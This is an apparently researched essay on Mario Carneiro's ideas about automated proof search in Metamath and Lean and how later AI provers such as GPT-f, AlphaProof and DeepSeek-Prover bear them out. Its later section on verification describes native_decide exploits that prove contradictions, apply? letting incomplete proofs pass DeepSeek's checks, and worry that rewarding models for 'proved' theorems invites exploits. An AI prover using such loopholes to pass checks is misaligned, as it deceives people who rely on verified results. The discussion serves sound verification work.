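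Polu's point holds for any single step. When someone tells Yamma to apply modus ponens to a goal, it postpones the choice of P by writing a placeholder, &W1, and continues with the goals &W1 and "&W1 implies the goal". The developers of mmj2 planned similar placeholders, which notes on the Metamath site call "work expressions".

However, a later step can fill the placeholder. Suppose a program applies transitivity to 3 + 2 = 5 and leaves the middle term B open. If it then matches the new goal B = 5 with the library's 4 + 1 = 5, unification sets B to 4 + 1. The program picks a theorem instead of inventing an expression. The proofs in Megill's list, such as DD2D112, all work this way. They contain no expressions, and unification recovers every formula.

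Postponing the choice widens the search, by Carneiro's own branching argument, because a bare placeholder such as &W1 matches all N theorems. If the model instead writes out a definite P, the next goal is an ordinary formula that few theorems match, but that P may be useless, or the model may never propose the right one. Unification is therefore most useful when the placeholder sits inside a larger formula, as in B = 5, or when something else has already narrowed the choice of theorems.

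The 2023 paper has a good example of such narrowing. Two provers showed that the geometric mean of two, three or four positive numbers is at most their arithmetic mean. They had a general lemma about finite lists of numbers, but needed a list to apply it to. Unification built the list using library theorems about sums over lists of two, three and four items. But the human proofs had determined which theorems the provers received, and none of the provers tested could prove the general lemma itself.

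In September 2020, Jason Rute proposed that a conventional program could fill in the substitutions that the goal determines, so that the network would generate only the rest. For 3 + 2 = 5, GPT-f had to write out A, B and C, although the goal already determined A and C. Polu and Sutskever report that a step generally took hundreds of tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, so there was room to shorten the output. They did not test a version that left the determined substitutions to unification.

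Carneiro and Polu agreed more than their exchange might suggest. Both singled out modus ponens as a source of the explosion, and both wanted a learned model to choose which steps to try. Both also accepted a search that can miss proofs, Polu when discussing GPT-f's samples and Carneiro when discussing tactics. They differed on how much the model should write, and neither offered an experiment to settle this.

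### Graphics processors

Jon P had also asked whether graphics processors (GPUs) could speed up brute force enough to find proofs of reasonable length. Carneiro answered that they are poorly suited to most proof work. A GPU is fast when it performs the same operation on many pieces of data at once, and it is hard to find a part of proof search that looks like "do the same thing to these 1000 data elements". He thought ordinary processors could run a small search on several threads in the background while a person writes a proof.

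Unification illustrates the difficulty, because a program compares two formulas symbol by symbol and each step depends on what it has just found, so a thousand comparisons soon follow different steps. Discher gave the same explanation in October 2022, after a version of his program built with Nvidia's compiler ran slightly slower than the ordinary one. This is weak evidence, since he had not redesigned the program for a GPU, and he said an expert might find a way to make it work. He was also running out of memory, so faster arithmetic would not have helped him much. His experience does support Carneiro on ordinary processors, since by May 2023 he was using 288 processor cores on six machines to filter redundant proofs.

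Running a neural network, by contrast, consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which GPUs do best. GPT-f's 32 proposals for a goal all start from the same text, so OpenAI could compute them together as one batch. The GPU hours that OpenAI used for testing went into generating proposals, while a separate Python program did the parsing and substitution. Jon P asked about brute-force search and mmj2's unify command, and Carneiro's answer fits those well, but it does not apply to the learned heuristics that Carneiro recommended in the same post.

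## What Carneiro measured and said about later provers

Two years after answering Jon P, Carneiro and colleagues published an experiment in which they ran classical automated provers, which use no language model, on the whole of set.mm. They wanted to give Metamath a hammer, a tool that sends a user's goal to such provers and turns any proof they find into one that Metamath's kernel accepts. Isabelle, Coq, Mizar and HOL already had hammers.

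### Translating the library for classical provers

Classical provers cannot read Metamath files, so Carneiro and colleagues translated the library in three stages:

1. Carneiro's Metamath Zero software split theorems that cover several ordinary statements. In Metamath, "there is an x such that x = y" covers both the case where x and y are different variables and the case where they are the same one. The split added 218 theorems, for a total of 40,556.
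2. The software then converted the theorems to higher-order logic, where a formula that may depend on x becomes a function of x.
3. Another program wrote a separate problem for each theorem, which asked the provers to derive it from the premises of its human proof.

The third stage came in three versions, and the theorem sylan9eq shows how they differ. It states that if φ implies A = B and ψ implies B = C, then φ and ψ together imply A = C. The human proof uses two earlier theorems, one about combining implications and one about the transitivity of equality. In the first version, a prover needs both, because "implies" and "=" are just names without a fixed meaning. The second version replaces ten such symbols with the provers' built-in logic, so a prover can prove sylan9eq without any earlier theorems. The third version replaces 11 more symbols.

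With 10 seconds per problem, a prover called E solved 11,456 problems in the first version and 20,352 in the second, which uses the built-in logic. A proof that relies on built-in logic is harder to turn back into Metamath steps, so Carneiro and colleagues also translated the library into first-order logic, a simpler language in which variables cannot stand for functions.

### What the provers proved

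| Premises supplied | Prover | Time per problem | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of the human proof | E | 10 seconds | 50% |
| Those of the human proof | Vampire | 280 seconds | 58% |
| Those of the human proof | Zipperposition | 280 seconds | 63% |
| Those of the human proof | All runs combined | up to 1,200 seconds per run | 68% |
| Selected by a program | Vampire | seven runs of 60 seconds | 36% |
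| Selected by a program, first-order version | Vampire | four runs of 60 seconds | 30% |

Extra time helped E very little. Six times as long, 60 seconds instead of 10, raised its total from 20,352 to 21,001.

The choice of premises mattered more. For the last two rows, a program ranked the earlier theorems by how the proofs of similar theorems had used them, learning only from proofs that came before the theorem in question. In the higher-order version, Vampire did best with the top 120 premises, finding 12,043 proofs in 60 seconds. It found 9,112 with the top 10 and 11,582 with the top 240, compared with 8,509 when it was given the entire earlier library.

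The released tool, mm-hammer, tries four selections in parallel for 60 seconds. Vampire's proofs lack the detail needed to translate them into Metamath, so the tool uses Vampire only to narrow down the premises. It then passes these to Prover9, a weaker prover with more detailed output. Given the premises used in the human proofs, Prover9 found about 15,000 proofs, and the translation back into Metamath worked for all of them.

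### Why 68% and 56% measure different abilities

The paper does not mention GPT-f. Its 68% is higher than GPT-f's 56%, but the provers had an easier task in that test. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, a prover would receive the few theorems that the human proof uses, such as the definition of 5 and the rule for regrouping sums, and would only have to combine them. GPT-f received only the statement and had to find those theorems among tens of thousands.

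The two figures also count different things. Every GPT-f proof is a Metamath proof that a kernel has checked, whereas the classical experiment counted a problem as solved once a prover had found a proof in the prover's own logic. The 15,000 proofs that were translated back into Metamath amount to about 37% of the library.

mm-hammer's 30% is the result most comparable to GPT-f's, since mm-hammer has to select its premises and produce a Metamath proof. GPT-f proved nearly twice that share, but it had two advantages. OpenAI picked the test theorems at random, so the training data could include proofs from later in the library than the theorem being tested. GPT-f also had up to 32 attempts per theorem on graphics processors, while mm-hammer runs for one minute on ordinary processors. Neither team compared the two kinds of prover on the same theorems with the same resources.

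### Lean provers and the interface they needed

OpenAI's next prover worked in Lean. In the thread *Lean GPT-f beta*, Han (2021) released a tactic that queries a version of GPT-f for the next proof step. Training the model on both human-written tactics and data extracted from mathlib's finished proofs raised its success rate on held-out theorems from 32% to 48%. It proved 37% of about 2,800 theorems that contributors later added to mathlib. Carneiro did not post in the thread.

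The machine-learning researcher Swope (2020) started the thread *HOList or Lean?*, where Carneiro wrote on 20 May 2021 that almost all theorem provers were "designed for interfacing with humans, not ML systems". He said that researchers therefore had to use them in ways their designers never intended, which caused overhead, poor data and worse learning. He suggested that machine-learning researchers write down their requirements so that developers could support them. He added that he was not a machine-learning researcher and that he did not want to make things harder for future systems that used Metamath Zero.

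Aidan Swope wanted to spread a search over many machines, and asked whether a prover could "blindly trust" a proof state sent to it from outside. On 25 May, Carneiro proposed that the prover keep all the states itself and give out only their numbers. The learned model would send a state's number and a tactic, and the prover would return the number of the resulting state. Since only valid steps would create numbers, the prover would never have to rely on a state from outside. The model would also have to signal when it no longer needed a state, so that the prover could free the memory.

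Jason Rute pointed out that a proof also depends on its environment, the definitions and theorems loaded so far. Carneiro answered with a second set of commands, which could load a file up to a given theorem, start a new proof, or add a finished theorem to the environment. One command added a theorem without a proof. When Swope asked how best to connect a model to Lean, Carneiro said the interface GPT-f appeared to use was probably the best option at the time.

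On 1 June 2021 Polu released lean-gym, which he described as "loosely following" Carneiro's proposal. His example proves that if a prime p divides the product of two integers m and n, then p divides the absolute value of m or of n. Three tactics lead from state 0 to state 3. A fourth, simp, fails, but state 3 remains available, so the next attempt starts from there and finishes the proof. OpenAI had run more than 128 copies of the program at once, each handling at least 64 searches.

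In February 2022 OpenAI announced a prover for olympiad problems that reached 41.2% on miniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems. Carneiro corrected one line of algebra in the announcement the same day, in a thread Bailey had opened, *Solving (Some) Formal Olympiad Problems* (Bailey 2022). The informal proof of the first problem ended with x − p = x − 2 − 2p instead of x − p = 2 − 2p, and Polu fixed it within hours. The error was in the explanation for readers, so it is not evidence about the prover. Bolton Bailey had found a more serious typo, an f in place of a g in a formal statement, which made that problem much easier than the original.

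In July 2024, Wieser announced in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* that AlphaProof had solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean. AlphaProof had trained on millions of problems that another model had translated from ordinary language.

### What a successful check establishes

Carneiro's later posts deal mainly with whether a proof that Lean accepts is really a proof. Lean files can run programs, including ones that interfere with the checking. Rute (2025) opened a thread on this problem in December 2025, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, in which Niels Voss posted a dated list of earlier discussions. According to Voss, Carneiro suggested in September 2023 treating Lean as an untrusted proof compiler, so that Lean only produces the proof and a separate program decides whether it is valid.

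Voss also credits Carneiro with an October 2023 exploit that used native_decide, a tactic that compiles a program, runs it and accepts the result as proved. The exploit proved a contradiction without leaving the usual trace in Lean's list of axioms. A simpler exploit from May 2025 shows how native_decide can prove a contradiction. It calls a function on 0 and then on 0 + 1 − 1, which are equal. The function reads a hidden counter that has changed by the second call, so native_decide confirms that the results differ, even though equal inputs must logically give equal results.

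Carneiro wrote on 12 May 2025 that his own checker, lean4lean, did not support native_decide. To support it, he would have to formalize enough of Lean's compiler to prove that the compiled program matches the one in the proof. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, found native_decide in 11 of the miniF2F solutions published for Kimina-Prover, a learned prover, though the use examined there looked harmless.

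In November 2024, someone proposed paying rewards for Lean proofs. According to Voss, Carneiro objected that Lean was a poor fit for this and that money would encourage people to look for exploits. GasStationManager made a similar argument about training, where a model is rewarded for the number of theorems it "proves". For example, users in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, which Jiang (2025) began, had just found that both proofs in the appendix of DeepSeek's paper were incomplete. The proofs relied on apply?, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits. If it found none, the Lean version DeepSeek used could close the goal anyway, without warning that a proof was missing.

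GasStationManager gave another of these faulty proofs to two general language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, without access to Lean. Both spotted the apply? line. On 24 May 2025 Carneiro replied, "lol, I want to use this now to grade those AI slop RH proofs", meaning supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. He was joking, not judging AI-written Lean code in general. Both models then rejected a different proof that had passed Lean's checks, so the method was less reliable than it looked.

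Carneiro was more specific in a thread about a long AI-written proof of the strong prime number theorem, a sharper form of a theorem he had formalized in Metamath. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) asked how anyone could verify such a project. Rute relayed Carneiro's opinion that the code of SafeVerify, a tool for this purpose, looked good and secure, but that the tool trusts every file the proof imports. On 18 September 2025 Carneiro explained that running lean4lean or lean4checker on a single file shows that the file is correct if its imports are correct.

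Suppose the main theorem is in file A, which imports file B, which imports mathlib. Checking A shows only that the theorem holds if B is correct. Checking B as well shows that the theorem holds if mathlib is correct. The two checks can run at the same time, and someone who has already checked mathlib doesn't need to check anything else. These checks do not establish that the formal statement expresses what its author meant, which Rute listed as a separate question.

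Carneiro's guarantee also assumes that the kernel has no bugs. According to Voss's list, Carneiro found one in May 2025 while developing lean4lean, and it has since been fixed. Another was found after Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, on 25 July 2026. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent one, accepted the disproof. The Lean developers, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traced the error to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, a way of defining data in terms of itself. They released a fix an hour after receiving the report.

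Checking with a second kernel therefore did not help in this case. Lean (2026) lists lean4lean, which Carneiro wrote in Lean, alongside Nanoda and others.

### His 2021 points and the later systems

In June 2021 Carneiro recommended a search guided by a learned model, with tactics as its steps. OpenAI's 2022 prover did this. Its model proposed tactics, Lean tried them, and the program chose which branch to continue. Carneiro's assumption that provers search a tree has held up less well. In July 2024 Polu wrote that he had tried hard to get more out of one well-known form of tree search, but had never convinced himself that it worked better than sampling proofs directly and retraining on the successful ones.

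Carneiro's idea that a network should name a theorem and leave the substitutions to unification also works in Lean, at least for some steps. Commelin (2021), in *LeanStep (Jason + Jesse's talk)*, opened a thread in which Han posted proofs by Lean GPT-f. One proof has to bound the size of a sum f₁(x) + f₂(x). The model applies transitivity, which needs a middle term, but instead of writing out that term it names the triangle inequality and leaves blanks for the two arguments. Lean fills the blanks with f₁(x) and f₂(x), which makes the middle term |f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)|. Polu's objection still applies where no library theorem supplies the missing expression. Rute noted in July 2021 that Lean GPT-f could also write such expressions itself.

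Carneiro's estimate that brute force fails above about 15 steps does not apply to classical provers, as his own experiment showed. E took 12 seconds to prove a matrix inverse formula whose Metamath proof has 73 steps, and 30 seconds to prove a theorem about products of extended reals whose proof has 127. E was given the premises used in the human proofs, and it does not try everything, because it uses fixed rules to decide which formulas to combine next. Still, these results show how far a search can get without a learned model once something else has narrowed down the library. mm-hammer's 30% success rate within a minute also supports his view that ordinary processors could run a useful search in the background.

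Carneiro had complained that developers designed provers for people. One such design choice let incomplete proofs through DeepSeek's checks, a problem he had not mentioned. Eric Wieser explained in the DeepSeek thread that `apply?` closes a goal it cannot prove so that users do not see an annoying error message while they work.

Carneiro's older prediction about readability has fared worse. In March 2020 he thought machine-learned proofs were extremely unlikely to be harder to understand than the originals, because a model picks up human habits. AlphaProof's solution to the olympiad's second problem begins with a proof by induction on the number 12, in which the base case contains the whole argument and the induction step is trivial. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, suggested that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs. If so, Carneiro's reason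 does not apply to AlphaProof.

Two of Carneiro's 2021 points remain untested. None of these systems tried brute-force search on graphics processors, which he had doubts about. Nor did any of them show that a prover can shorten later proofs by adding its own theorems to the library, although Carneiro's interface had a command for adding them. One long proof by DeepSeek-Prover V2 instead proves p = 2 at least three times within a few lines. Buzzard (2026), in *sloplib*, expected an AI-written library to contain proofs ten times as long as an expert's and many lemmas that did not belong there. He asked what would happen to such a library in the long term, and whether it would collapse.
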